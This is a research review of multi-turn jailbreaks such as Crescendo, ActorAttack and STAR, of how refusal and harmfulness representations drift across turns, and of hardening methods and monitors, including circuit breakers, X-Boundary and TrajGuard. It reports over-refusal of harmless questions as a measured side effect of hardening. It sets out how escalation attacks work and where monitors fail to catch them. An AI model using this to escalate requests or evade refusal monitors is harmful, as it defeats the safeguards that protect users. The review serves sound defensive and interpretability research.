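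The only evidence so far for the top-right cell is behavioural. In Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word example, the model became unlikely to comply when the first message was missing, or when the history was complete but the last message pointed to the word itself. The attack needed both the history and the right last message, so the question of which one moves the representation may not have a single answer.

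### Tests on the final answer

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their probe scored a fixed Crescendo answer as more benign when earlier turns were included. To find out which part of the history was responsible, they ran two more tests on the same five conversations, again keeping the answer unchanged.

In one test, they put everything before the answer into a single user message, without the markers that show which parts the model wrote. The harmful share barely changed. The probe's reading seems to depend on what the earlier text contains and hardly at all on who appears to have written it. This fits poorly with the comparison to the foot-in-the-door technique, because if the model were staying consistent with its own earlier replies, presenting them as the user's text should have weakened the effect.

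They also had the circuit-breaker model write a new answer to each merged message. It produced the harmful content in four cases and refused in the fifth, the firearm conversation. This isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies. If the harmful share barely changed for the firearm conversation too, then the reading on the old answer did not predict the refusal, which is a limit of the method.

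In the second test, Bullwinkel and colleagues blocked attention between the final answer and the model's earlier replies. Attention lets a language model draw on earlier tokens while it computes the hidden state of a later one. In some conversations, including the methamphetamine one, the harmful share rose, so the model's own replies had been making the answer look more benign. In others it changed much less, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages accounted for most of the effect there.

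The small changes are hard to interpret because the test, as described, seems to block only the direct path from the earlier replies to the final answer. The user's later messages could still attend to those replies, and the final answer could attend to the user's messages, so some of the same information may have reached the final answer indirectly.

Their comparison with a direct request, which consistently raised the harmful share, is the diagonal move in the table. It removes the history and also replaces the attacker's last message, so the rise could come from the explicit wording, the missing context or both. Their test with only the last exchange separates these causes better because it keeps the attacker's message.

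The tests support the benign-region view's claim that surrounding text can make a harmful answer look harmless. They give less support to the idea that this has to happen turn by turn, since one long message had the same effect.

### Four versions of the same conversation

For each turn of each attack, Husieva and Alvarez gave the model four different inputs:

- **Full context** contains the whole conversation up to that turn, with its turns intact.
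- **No context** contains only the current user message. If harmfulness is readable here, the message carries it without help from the history.
- **Neutral context** contains harmless filler turns followed by the original goal, stated outright. The filler matches the depth and length of a real attack, which separates the effect of coming late in a conversation from the effect of what was said earlier.
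- **Compressed context** contains the full conversation joined into one user message, so the words remain but the turn boundaries and roles don't.

Across models and attacks, harmful and benign conversations were easiest to separate with full context. Removing or compressing the history generally lowered the AUROC. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the harmfulness signal depends on information accumulated during the conversation, not just on the current message.

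This partly answers the objection that separability rises only because later messages are more explicit. Husieva and Alvarez note in an appendix that if the content and style of the attacker's message determined the representation, removing the history should make little difference. Removing it did make a difference, so explicit late messages can't be the whole explanation.

But the missing information could be about the conversation's subject rather than about harm. Suppose an attack and a harmless conversation about gardening both end with a request for more detail on the second point. Nobody could tell the two requests apart without their histories, and the histories would show the subject as well as any harmful intent. Since the harmful and benign test goals differ in subject, a direction that detected only sensitive topics would also have a lower AUROC without the history.

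The fall may also come partly from fitting the direction on one kind of input and testing it on another. A direction fitted on full conversations will probably do worse on isolated or compressed messages for that reason alone. To rule this out, one would fit a separate direction on each of the four kinds of input and compare how well each direction works on the kind it was fitted on.

The neutral version differs from the real attack in both its history and its last message, so comparing the two can't show which of these moves the representation. Comparing the neutral version with the same goal sent alone is more useful, because the only difference is the filler. Husieva and Alvarez don't comment separately on how the neutral version performed.

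Still, the result is a problem for the strongest form of the benign-region view, in which the history hides the harm completely. If that were true, removing the history should make an attack no harder to recognise, and perhaps easier. Instead, removing it made attacks harder to recognise at the end of the user's message.

### Why compression gave different results

Merging the conversation into one message barely changed Bullwinkel and colleagues' reading but generally lowered Husieva and Alvarez's AUROC. Both results could be right for several reasons.

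The results may differ largely because they were measured at different token positions. Hidden states in a reply reflect the reply's text, which was identical in both of Bullwinkel and colleagues' conditions. The end of the user's message has no such shared text, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that refusal forms around the markers there, so a change in turn structure could plausibly matter more. Husieva and Alvarez describe the earlier result as evidence that content outweighs turn structure "on the response side", so they don't treat it as a contradiction.

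The two statistics can also disagree about the same states. In the invented example from the previous section, attacks averaged 1.2 at the last turn, benign dialogues averaged −1.0, and the single-turn boundary was at 2. Now suppose that compression leaves the attacks exactly where they are but moves the benign dialogues up to 0:

| Input | Average for attacks | Average for benign dialogues | Attacks on the benign side | AUROC |
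|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.2 | −1.0 | 79% | 0.94 |
| Compressed | 1.2 | 0 | 79% | 0.80 |

Researchers would report a clear loss of separability if they compared attacks with benign dialogues, but no change if they looked only at attacks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did.

The attacks differ as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues used only successful Crescendo conversations, while Husieva and Alvarez included other attacks and failed attempts. Husieva and Alvarez found that compression "generally" lowered the AUROC, so there may be exceptions. Taking both measurements on one set of conversations would be fairly easy. Until someone does, the choice of token seems the most likely explanation.

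### Changing the history and watching the behaviour

Li and colleagues studied the same question by looking at the model's behavior. They removed parts of STAR one at a time and tested each version on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Removing the history caused the largest drop, 25.5 points. They conclude that these failures "cannot be attributed to isolated prompts".

That conclusion is too strong, because a well-framed prompt was enough for most of these requests. The attack succeeded on roughly 70% of them without any history, compared with 94.0% for the complete attack. Each prompt still contained the role and the softened wording, and the attacker could keep trying.

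In a further experiment, Li and colleagues kept the final question fixed and altered the history in three ways:

- They shuffled the order of the earlier scenes, averaging over three random orders. Compliance fell substantially even though the content was the same.
- They shortened the history, either by cutting each scene to 30% or 50% of its length or by keeping only the last one or two scenes. Compliance fell here too.
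- They inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end, or put one in place of the opening scene. Every version lowered compliance, most of all when the refusal came late or replaced the opening.

Since the question never changed, the history must have affected what the model did, but which property of the history mattered is less clear. Shuffling changes which scene comes just before the question and can also make the story incoherent. Replacing the opening with a refusal also removes a scene, and that refusal was more strongly worded than the inserted ones. Keeping the last two scenes produced less compliance than keeping only the last, which fits badly with the idea that each scene pushes the model a little further. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra scene acts as noise once the early context is gone.

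STAR also puts the role, the history and the new question into one templated prompt, so its "history" is closer to Husieva and Alvarez's compressed version than to a series of real turns.

The results are mixed evidence for the view that refusal falls at the start and stays low. The high success rate without history suggests that the attack succeeds mostly because of the opening framing. But if one late refusal in the text can make the model resist again, the change at turn 1 isn't permanent. Li and colleagues don't report refusal projections for the altered histories. If their account is right, the projection should jump back up when a refusal is inserted.

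The same finding complicates another comparison in *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks that includes some experiments of its own. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a long conversation is enough to make a model stop refusing. They sent each harmful request directly, repeated it with minor rewording after each refusal, or led up to it gradually from safe topics. The repeated and gradual conversations were of similar length.

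| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeated request | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradual escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repeating a refused request barely helped, so length alone can't explain why escalation works. But repetition also fills the conversation with refusals, which seem to make further refusals more likely. The gap between the last two rows probably reflects both the benefit of a gradual approach and the effect of those earlier refusals.

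A second experiment in the review varied the questions that came before a fixed harmful one. On Llama-3, attacks succeeded 82% of the time when the earlier questions became steadily more malicious, 48% when questions of mixed severity came in random order, and 46% when all of them were mild. On Mistral, the steady and random orders both reached 100%. On Vicuna-7B, mild questions and steadily worsening ones both reached 96%, while the random order reached 24%. The order of the earlier questions can matter a great deal, but its effect differs between models.

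Much of the history may also be unnecessary once the attacker has found the right later messages. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed early attacker messages, had the model generate new replies to the rest, and found that on average about half the messages were enough to reach the same score. They point out that the removed messages may still have helped the attacker work out what to ask later.

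### The latest message and very long conversations

The best evidence that the latest message matters more than the history comes from a study of personas. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant persona. The researchers used an embedding of each user message, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to predict where the model's next reply would fall along that direction. The embeddings explained 53–77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The researchers conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

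If harmfulness worked the same way, a model might return to normal as soon as the user changed the subject. But the researchers acknowledge that the latest message isn't independent of the history. A message about a distressing subject usually comes from a conversation that has been about that subject for some time, so it also gives information about the history. When a conversation stays on one subject, the representation may not move much between replies either, leaving little change to predict. And a persona direction may behave differently from a harmfulness direction.

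Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found signs of the opposite pattern. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialist medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every message. The harmful request came first, so this was sustained pressure rather than an escalation attack in the strict sense.

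The share of safe replies was 85–100% at the first reply, 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. Depth counts messages from both sides, so depths 11 and 101 are the model's sixth and fifty-first replies. With Llama-3.2-3B and the medical request, for example, the share fell to about 45% by depth 11. For the depth-11 figures, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives for every message after the first, which gives 2,048 paths per conversation tree. Many of those paths share their early messages, so they aren't independent tests, but the averages over ten trees show the same decline.

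Over the longer conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became safer while the model's replies became less safe. The gap was clearest after depth 30 to 40. Salmani and Lewis infer that the harmfulness of the latest message can't explain the decline by itself, and suggest that earlier concessions make later ones more likely.

They caution that accumulated history may not be the only cause. A message that the classifier labels safe can still pursue the harmful goal by referring to something earlier in the conversation. The number of turns, the user's messages and the model's replies also change together, and the study never holds the latest message fixed. It measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether the models represented the requests as less harmful or still represented the harm and answered anyway.

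The slow decline shows that resistance doesn't always collapse at the start. Nearly all the first replies were safe, and replies were still becoming less safe dozens of turns later. A monitor that checked only the opening turns for a sudden loss of refusal would have missed most of these failures, even if it worked well against an attack like STAR that opens with a tailored role.

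## How drift differs between models that resist and models that yield

If internal drift helps explain why escalation attacks succeed, it should look different when they fail. Researchers can test this by comparing a hardened model with the original model, successful attacks with failed attacks on the same model, or one model family with another. These comparisons are easy to confuse. Some attacks still succeed against a hardened model, so measurements from it may come entirely from those conversations. Model families differ in size, training data and chat format as well as in how often attacks on them succeed.

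### Models trained to resist

Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same drift in the circuit-breaker model as in the original. As they restored more of the conversation, their probes labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful. They chose five attacks that had succeeded against the circuit-breaker model, and all five also succeeded against the original. Because neither model resisted in any of these conversations, the result doesn't show that a model that resists an attack drifts like one that yields. The sizes of the two drifts also can't be compared, because each model had a different probe at a different layer.

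Their method could still test resistance, because the answer it measures doesn't have to come from the model being tested. Researchers could take a Crescendo conversation that the circuit-breaker model refused to complete, attach the harmful answer that the original model gave, and see whether the harmful share stays high.

Training on answers from multi-turn attacks makes models more resistant. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended circuit-breaker training by adding such answers to the examples whose hidden states the training disrupts. The answers came from ActorAttack conversations with a DeepSeek model, and only those that a classifier judged harmful were kept. Attack success fell sharply, but the models also began refusing many harmless questions, such as one about the health effects of methamphetamine. These questions, which Lu and colleagues call boundary-safe, mention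 something sensitive, and their hidden states lie close to the harmful ones, so training that disrupts the harmful states tends to disrupt theirs too.

The remedy has two parts. Lu and colleagues add boundary-safe questions with helpful answers to the retain set, and they add a loss term that pushes the two kinds of state apart:

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\text{new}},\, b_{\text{orig}})\big)$$

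Here $r_{\text{new}}$ is the hidden state of the model being trained when it processes a refusal of a harmful request, and $b_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's hidden state on a boundary-safe question with its answer. The term uses refusals because the rest of the training moves most harmful states towards the refusal states. Keeping refusals away from boundary-safe answers should therefore keep the harmful states away too.

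If each state were just two numbers, a refusal at (3, 4) and a boundary-safe answer at (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25, so the loss would be 0.96. Moving the refusal to (−3, 4) would make the two states perpendicular and reduce the loss to zero. The retain set also contains refusals, and a separate loss term penalises any change to them, so the two terms partly conflict.

The table shows how each addition affected Mistral-7B. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, averaged over four benchmarks.

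| Training | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 12% |
| Circuit breaking, single-turn data | 46% | 20% | 24% |
| Multi-turn answers added | 15% | 12% | 46% |
| Boundary-safe answers added | 13.5% | 14% | 28% |
| Separation term added (X-Boundary) | 16% | 14% | 20% |

The multi-turn answers made the biggest difference against ActorAttack, the attack that produced them. Against Crescendo, single-turn data had already halved the success rate. The Crescendo rates are all even percentages, which suggests 50 attempts per model, so the difference between 20% and 14% would be three attacks.

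The extra data may not have taught the models anything about conversations. According to an appendix, Lu and colleagues paired each multi-turn answer with the corresponding single-turn request before adding it to the circuit breaker set. The improvement may therefore come from covering more kinds of harmful answers. That would fit Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion that the original circuit breaker set lacked examples like their firearm conversation.

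The two studies also report different results for ordinary circuit breakers. On Llama-3-8B, Lu and colleagues found that training on single-turn data alone cut Crescendo's success rate from 34% to 18%, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a fall from 64.2% to 54.2%. The lower starting rate in Lu and colleagues' study suggests that they used a weaker version of Crescendo, and a more persistent attacker might do much better against X-Boundary too.

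The separation term and the boundary-safe data removed most of the extra refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the average over-refusal rate was 9% originally, 35% after circuit breaking with multi-turn answers, and 15% with X-Boundary. On one benchmark, PHTest, X-Boundary still raised the rate from 14% to 29%. The results on another, OR-Bench, probably understate over-refusal because the boundary-safe training questions come from the same source. Scores for general knowledge, maths and coding hardly changed.

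Lu and colleagues plotted hidden states from layer 10 of Llama-3-8B with t-SNE, which can exaggerate clusters. They also measured angles between average states, which is better evidence, and found that refusals and helpful answers to boundary-safe questions moved apart. These results don't measure drift, because every state comes from a single question and answer. A conversation might move the model's states less after hardening, or it might move them just as far and still end in a refusal.

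### A reasoning model that assesses harm first

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they can be hardened in a different way. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether such models can recognise harmful requests. It compared the probabilities that seven models gave to the words "benign" and "harmful" when completing a sentence that classified a request. The models told the requests apart almost perfectly, yet they often carried out the harmful ones. This resembles Husieva and Alvarez's view of escalation attacks, but the test used single requests, and the prompt explicitly asked for the judgement.

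In and colleagues blame the usual order of reasoning, which goes straight from restating the problem to solving it. They fine-tuned smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 examples that add a step in between, where the model states whether the request is harmful and why. If it is harmful, the model refuses without reasoning further. Otherwise it solves the problem.

They then ran Crescendo against models of four sizes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, with ten tasks per model and up to eight turns per attack. The original models gave a harmful reply in 21 of 40 conversations (52.5%), and the retrained ones in 6 of 40 (15%). Models trained with STAR-1, a rival method that also uses 1,000 examples, did so in 9 of 40. The STAR-1 models resisted every attack at the two smaller sizes but gave in to nearly half at the two larger ones, so either method could have come out ahead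 in a test at a single size.

In and colleagues say their model recognises the risk and refuses when the conversation turns towards harm. They illustrate this with one conversation about self-harm, but an attack on the same task succeeded against the 7B version. General caution may also explain some of the resistance. On XSTest, the 7B model refused 31.6% of safe prompts, up from zero, and the other three refused between 11% and 21%. Training on 3,000 examples cut the refusal rate to 2.4% at the two sizes they tried, but the Crescendo results come from the models trained on 1,000 examples.

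The assessment step seems to matter. When In and colleagues left it out of the training examples, the average rate of harmful replies to single messages rose from 14.3% to 31.5% on the 7B model and from 4.8% to 15.6% on the 8B model. But the untrained 7B model's rate was 82.2%, so much of the benefit came from the rest of the training.

These are all measurements of behaviour. The hidden states at the end of the user's message could drift as they did before the retraining, because the model writes its assessment after that point. The assessment might help by turning an existing harmfulness signal into a refusal.

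### Successful and failed attacks on the same model

Comparing attacks on a single model holds training constant. Husieva and Alvarez found that their success-versus-failure direction separated conversations less well than their harmfulness directions did, so it seems easier to detect what an attacker wants than to predict whether the attack will work. Li and colleagues' readings for X-Teaming and ActorAttack showed that a clearly positive refusal projection isn't a reliable sign of resistance either.

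In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) make a much larger comparison using only the text of the conversations. They collected 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded. They converted every message into a vector, using either word frequencies or a separate embedding model, so each conversation became a path through text-embedding space. They then measured properties of each path, such as its total length, how directly it moved from start to finish, and the longest stretch over which a coordinate never rose. They used these measurements in simple classifiers to predict whether each attack had succeeded.

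The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.99, but nearly all of it came from the length of the conversation. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations that reached six turns and cut them all to that length, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

They estimate the contribution of length with the same bell-curve model as in the invented example above, in which the AUROC depends only on $d$, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. They split this gap into a part due to length and a part due to the path's shape:

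$$d_{\text{full}}^2 = d_{\text{length}}^2 + d_{\text{shape}}^2$$

An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to $d$ = 3.35, and one of 0.70 to $d$ = 0.74. If length and shape vary independently within each group, length accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²)/3.35², or about 95%, of the squared gap.

Hidden-state studies could easily have the same problem. If failed attacks run longer than successful ones, a direction fitted to the last turns of both will partly represent how far the conversation had gone. This could apply to Husieva and Alvarez's success-versus-failure direction, although a difference in length should have made the outcomes easier to separate.

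The remaining signal appears early. Using only the first two turns, the better of the two classifiers had an AUROC of 0.61, while the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 was at chance, at 0.49. Llama Guard reached 0.58 with all six turns. The path classifier would still raise too many false alarms to be used on its own. Its best version caught about 68% of the attacks that went on to succeed, but only about a third of its warnings were correct.

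The early signal also comes from unusually slow successes. Judging from the published figures, the six-turn set contains nearly all the failures but only about 640 of roughly 5,240 successes, because most successful attacks ended sooner. It is unknown whether the first two turns of a faster attack would show the same signal.

Some of the signal may also come from recognising the target model. Crescendo succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 48% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 69%, Mistral Small 3.2 80% and Qwen2.5-7B 81%. If each model faced the same number of attacks, a classifier given only the name of the target model would have an AUROC of about 0.66 over the whole collection. The figure for the six-turn set could differ, and the shape of a path reveals the model only indirectly. Training and testing a classifier on each model separately would show how much this matters.

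Ozmen and Majumdar interpret the long stretches without a rise as the target gradually conceding. This is a guess, because the paths reflect only the wording of the messages, not whether the target represented the request as harmful or how close it came to refusing.

### One model family against another

*TrajGuard* contains the most striking contrast between models, but it measures drift within a single reply. Each step is one token that the model writes, so the results say nothing directly about drift from turn to turn. The researchers fitted a benign region and a harmful region to hidden states from isolated instructions, then scored the state at each step:

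$$P_t = d_B(h_t) - d_M(h_t)$$

Here $d_B$ and $d_M$ are the distances from the hidden state $h_t$ to the centres of the benign and harmful regions, adjusted for how widely each region spreads in different directions. A state at distance 6 from the benign centre and 9 from the harmful one scores −3. If those distances later change to 8 and 5, the score rises to 3. The detector treats a state as dangerous when a smoothed version of this score exceeds a threshold set using benign replies.

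On average, jailbroken replies from Llama-2-7B stayed on the safe side for more than 37 tokens (a sentence or two), while replies from Vicuna-7B crossed over almost immediately. The researchers suggest that the delay depends on how robust the model is. The attack success rates fit this, but two models aren't enough to establish a relationship. In the main evaluation, the twelve attacks succeeded an average of 52% of the time against an undefended Llama-2-7B and 75% against Vicuna-7B.

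Llama-2-7B also yielded in these conversations, since both curves come from jailbreaks that produced harmful replies. A long delay could just mean the model writes a longer introduction before reaching the harmful part.

The choice of attacks could also produce the contrast. Of the twelve attacks, only ActorAttack takes several turns, and the rest are single messages. *TrajGuard* doesn't specify which attacks the averaged curves include. If they include all the successful attacks, the two models' averages must come from very different mixtures, because a role-play template called AIM succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 1% of the time against Llama-2-7B. The type of attack also greatly affects timing. The detector typically stopped replies after 18 to 33 tokens, but it took 86 tokens to stop replies to DeepInception.

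Model families differ less in measurements across turns. Husieva and Alvarez saw separability rise in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Yet Llama and Qwen models don't seem equally resistant. In Lu and colleagues' tests, before any extra training, Crescendo succeeded on 34% of goals with Llama-3-8B and 62% with Qwen2.5-7B. Perhaps the models represent the harm about equally well but differ in how readily that representation leads to a refusal. The evidence is thin because it combines two studies that used different Llama versions and attack set-ups.

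Even the success rates depend heavily on the test. ActorAttack succeeded against Llama-3-8B 79% of the time in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, 37.5% in another with a different set of requests, and 58.5% in Lu and colleagues' experiments. A ranking of models from one of these tests might not hold in the others. Chang and colleagues also found that models trained identically from different random seeds can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so a difference between one Llama model and one Qwen model may not be typical of their families.

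None of these studies tracks harmfulness or refusal turn by turn in an open-weight model released in 2026. The direct measurements come mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. Das and Fioretto followed hidden states in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but mainly to detect attempts to extract private information. The gpt-oss-120b model would be a good candidate for a new study because its weights are public and it resisted more than half of Ozmen and Majumdar's attacks. (It was also the judge in that study, so another judge should check its success rate.)

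Size alone doesn't seem to make models much more resistant. In Li and colleagues' tests, Crescendo succeeded 60% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 62% against Llama-3-70B, and ActorAttack succeeded slightly more often against the larger model. Hidden states may still drift differently in models with similar success rates, so the findings from small models may not carry over even to larger models in the same family.

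## Whether the drift causes compliance

Hidden states move during an escalation attack, but that movement may not cause the model to comply. If the refusal projection is much lower by the last turn, the model's tendency to refuse may have weakened, which would help explain why the attack worked. The projection could also be lower because the conversation has reached a subject where it is normally low, or because a direction fitted on isolated requests no longer tracks refusal that far into a conversation.

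### When the subject changes

Li and colleagues warn against using a low refusal projection as an alarm, because harmless technical discussions and creative writing also have low projections. This is a problem for explaining attacks as well as detecting them. An attack that poses as a professional's technical question resembles an ordinary technical conversation, so its projection might be low for the same reasons.

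The control for this is a benign conversation that matches the attack in everything except the harm. It should have the same subject, length, role and style of message, and end with a request the model ought to answer. Researchers can then compare the two changes, as in this invented example:

| Conversation | Projection at first turn | Projection at last turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
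| Matched benign | 1.4 | 0.3 | −1.1 |

The projection fell by 1.3 during the attack, but it also fell by 1.1 in the benign conversation, so only 0.2 of the fall is specific to the attack. Without the benign conversation for comparison, the attack would seem to have caused the whole fall. If the projection had stayed at 1.4 in the benign conversation, the whole fall would be specific to the attack, but that still wouldn't prove that the fall made the model comply.

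*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* shows that harmless text can lower a harmfulness projection. It tested attacks that force the opening words of the model's reply. At the start of the reply, harmful requests had an average harmfulness projection of 2.80 without the attack, 0.22 with an opening that agreed to help, and −0.82 with an opening that merely introduced a fun fact. The model rarely refused after either opening, so the low readings may still be related to refusal. But they aren't specific to the attack, so a low reading alone doesn't show that the attack suppressed the harmfulness signal. Turn-by-turn studies face the same problem because they measure a different message at every turn.

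Husieva and Alvarez ran the attacks on topic-matched pairs of harmful and benign goals, so they already have most of what the comparison needs. They could fit the directions on half of the pairs and compare the changes in the other half. Their depth-matched control can't replace this comparison, because the harmless filler it puts before the goals doesn't match the subject of a real attack.

### When the direction changes its meaning

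Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They gave the model yes/no questions with the answer already filled in, and recorded its hidden state as it read the "Yes" or "No". A classifier trained to separate true answers from false ones gave them a factuality direction, and they obtained an ethics direction in the same way. They summarise each direction's performance with a margin:

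$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the right answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1.5 and 0.5, the question adds −2, and the classifier now labels the right answer as wrong and the wrong answer as right.

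A very short conversation was enough to make both the factuality and the ethics margins negative. The user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of each real answer, and two examples followed. The same thing happened in Qwen3 14B, though less clearly.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these directions tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than whether it was true, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a more robust factuality direction. It still flipped during two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one about chakras that ended with the model describing itself as a god. It flipped only on questions about the subject of the conversation, while the margin on basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

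The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how many it got right:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the related conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (after either one) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

Replaying a script from elsewhere had about the same effect as a conversation the model had taken part in. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the direction flipped back and forth as the model changed sides. Clearly fictional stories on related subjects had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations are more likely adapting to the role it is playing than reflecting a change in what it believes.

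The direction may have kept tracking factuality through these flips while the model came to represent claims about chakras as true, since it still separated true from false answers about basic science. If the harmfulness direction also keeps its meaning during an escalation attack, a low reading would support the benign-region view. Researchers could check this by adding unrelated requests, some plainly harmful and some harmless, to the end of an attack conversation. If the direction still separated them, it would be harder to attribute a low reading on the attacker's own request to a change in the direction's meaning.

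The steering results are harder to explain this way. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicted whether the model would answer yes. Adding this direction made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as with no earlier conversation. An intervention that works on an isolated request may therefore have the opposite effect later in a conversation, and a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

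Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this steering doesn't test whether the earlier flips changed the model's answers, because it uses a different direction at a different token. They also tested few conversations and didn't study harmfulness or refusal directions. Their results give a reason to check whether those directions flip late in an attack, but don't show that they do. Representations in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma also flipped, while those in the 4-billion-parameter one barely changed, so the problem may be worse in larger models.

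A direction may also represent the wrong thing from the start. Chang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction-end token for models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the last token explained 97–99% of the variation in the projections. In the data used for fitting, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction probably reflected mostly how the instructions ended. These models have only a billion parameters, and other sets of requests may not have this flaw. But Husieva and Alvarez fit their direction at the same token, so it would be worth checking how their messages end.

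### Removing and transplanting the refusal direction

Husieva and Alvarez report correlational results and leave interventions to future work. Interventions matter because a direction can predict refusal well without having much effect on it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two directions that are equally accurate at detecting when a model refuses to answer a question. Pushing the hidden states along one had only half the effect of pushing them along the other.

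The best evidence that the refusal direction affects behaviour comes from twelve of Chang and colleagues' models. They pretrained three models on the same data, then safety-trained each one four separate times, changing only the random seed. In each of the twelve resulting models, they edited every weight matrix that writes to the hidden states so that none could write along the model's refusal direction. The share of plainly harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose from 22–30% to 80–98%, an increase by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 in each model. Removing a random direction instead, in three of the models, changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

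Completely removing a direction is much more drastic than anything a conversation is likely to do. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues made smaller changes. They took one model and added or subtracted a multiple of its refusal direction, starting at the last token of the prompt and continuing through the reply. The multiples were in standard deviations of the model's projections across prompts. On 3,212 single-message jailbreaks, the average non-refusal rate was 74.1% at −2, 48.4% with no change and 21.4% at +2. (The absolute rates are too high, because the judge often mistook refusals of jailbreak prompts for compliance.)

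The refusal rate fell at every step, so even a modest drop in the refusal projection can make a model more compliant. There could still be a sharp boundary between refusing and complying, because if each prompt had its own threshold, the average over thousands of prompts would still change smoothly.

Chang and colleagues then transplanted projections from one model to another. For each prompt, they moved one model's projection to the value that a model from another pretraining run had on the same prompt, after putting both on a common scale. If projections help determine which jailbreaks succeed, the edited model should become vulnerable to the same prompts as the other model. They measure this as:

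$$\text{closure} = \frac{r_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{twin}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Each $r$ is a correlation between two models' non-refusal rates across prompts. The two models correlated at about 0.82 before the edit and about 0.90 after it. The unedited model correlated at about 0.98 with a "twin" from the same pretraining run that had a different safety-training seed. The closure is therefore roughly 0.08/0.16, or a half, and the exact average over three pairs of models was 0.483. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike than they had been before the edit.

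So the refusal projection partly determines which jailbreaks work, and differences as large as those between similar models are enough to matter. This makes it plausible that a falling refusal projection leads to compliance in escalation attacks, but doesn't prove it, because all the prompts were single messages and the models were very small. The X-Teaming attacks and the PAIR prompts in *HARC* also showed that a low projection isn't always needed.

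### Adding the harmfulness direction back

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026) tests the opposite intervention. With a forced opening, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B refused almost no harmful requests. The researcher then added the harmfulness direction back at various layers and strengths. At the two best settings, the model refused 71% and 83% of harmful requests, but it also refused 50% and 40% of benign ones, respectively. No setting restored refusals without this side effect.

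At one fixed layer and strength, adding the direction at every position made the model refuse 58% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones, compared with 48% and 12% when it was added only during the reply. According to the paper, this is because adding the direction to a benign prompt makes the model register the prompt as harmful.

The controls in this study show how easily such experiments can be misread. Random directions of the same size restored refusals of 14% of harmful requests on average, but individual directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so a comparison with just one could be badly misleading. Replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the reply with the average harmful one restored nearly every refusal, but so did replacing it with the average benign one, which suggests that almost any large disruption at that point could break the attack.

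A richer intervention worked better than the harmfulness direction. The researcher took the difference between the model's average state when it refused and its average state under attack, and added that difference during the early part of the reply. The model then refused 74% of harmful requests that hadn't been used to compute the difference, but none when a random vector of the same size was added instead. Refusals of benign requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

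These results show that the harmfulness direction can influence refusal even after the reply has begun to comply, but they don't show that escalation attacks work by weakening the model's representation of harmfulness. A forced opening comes after the request, so it can't change how the model represented the request. An escalation attack could, because it changes what comes before the last message.

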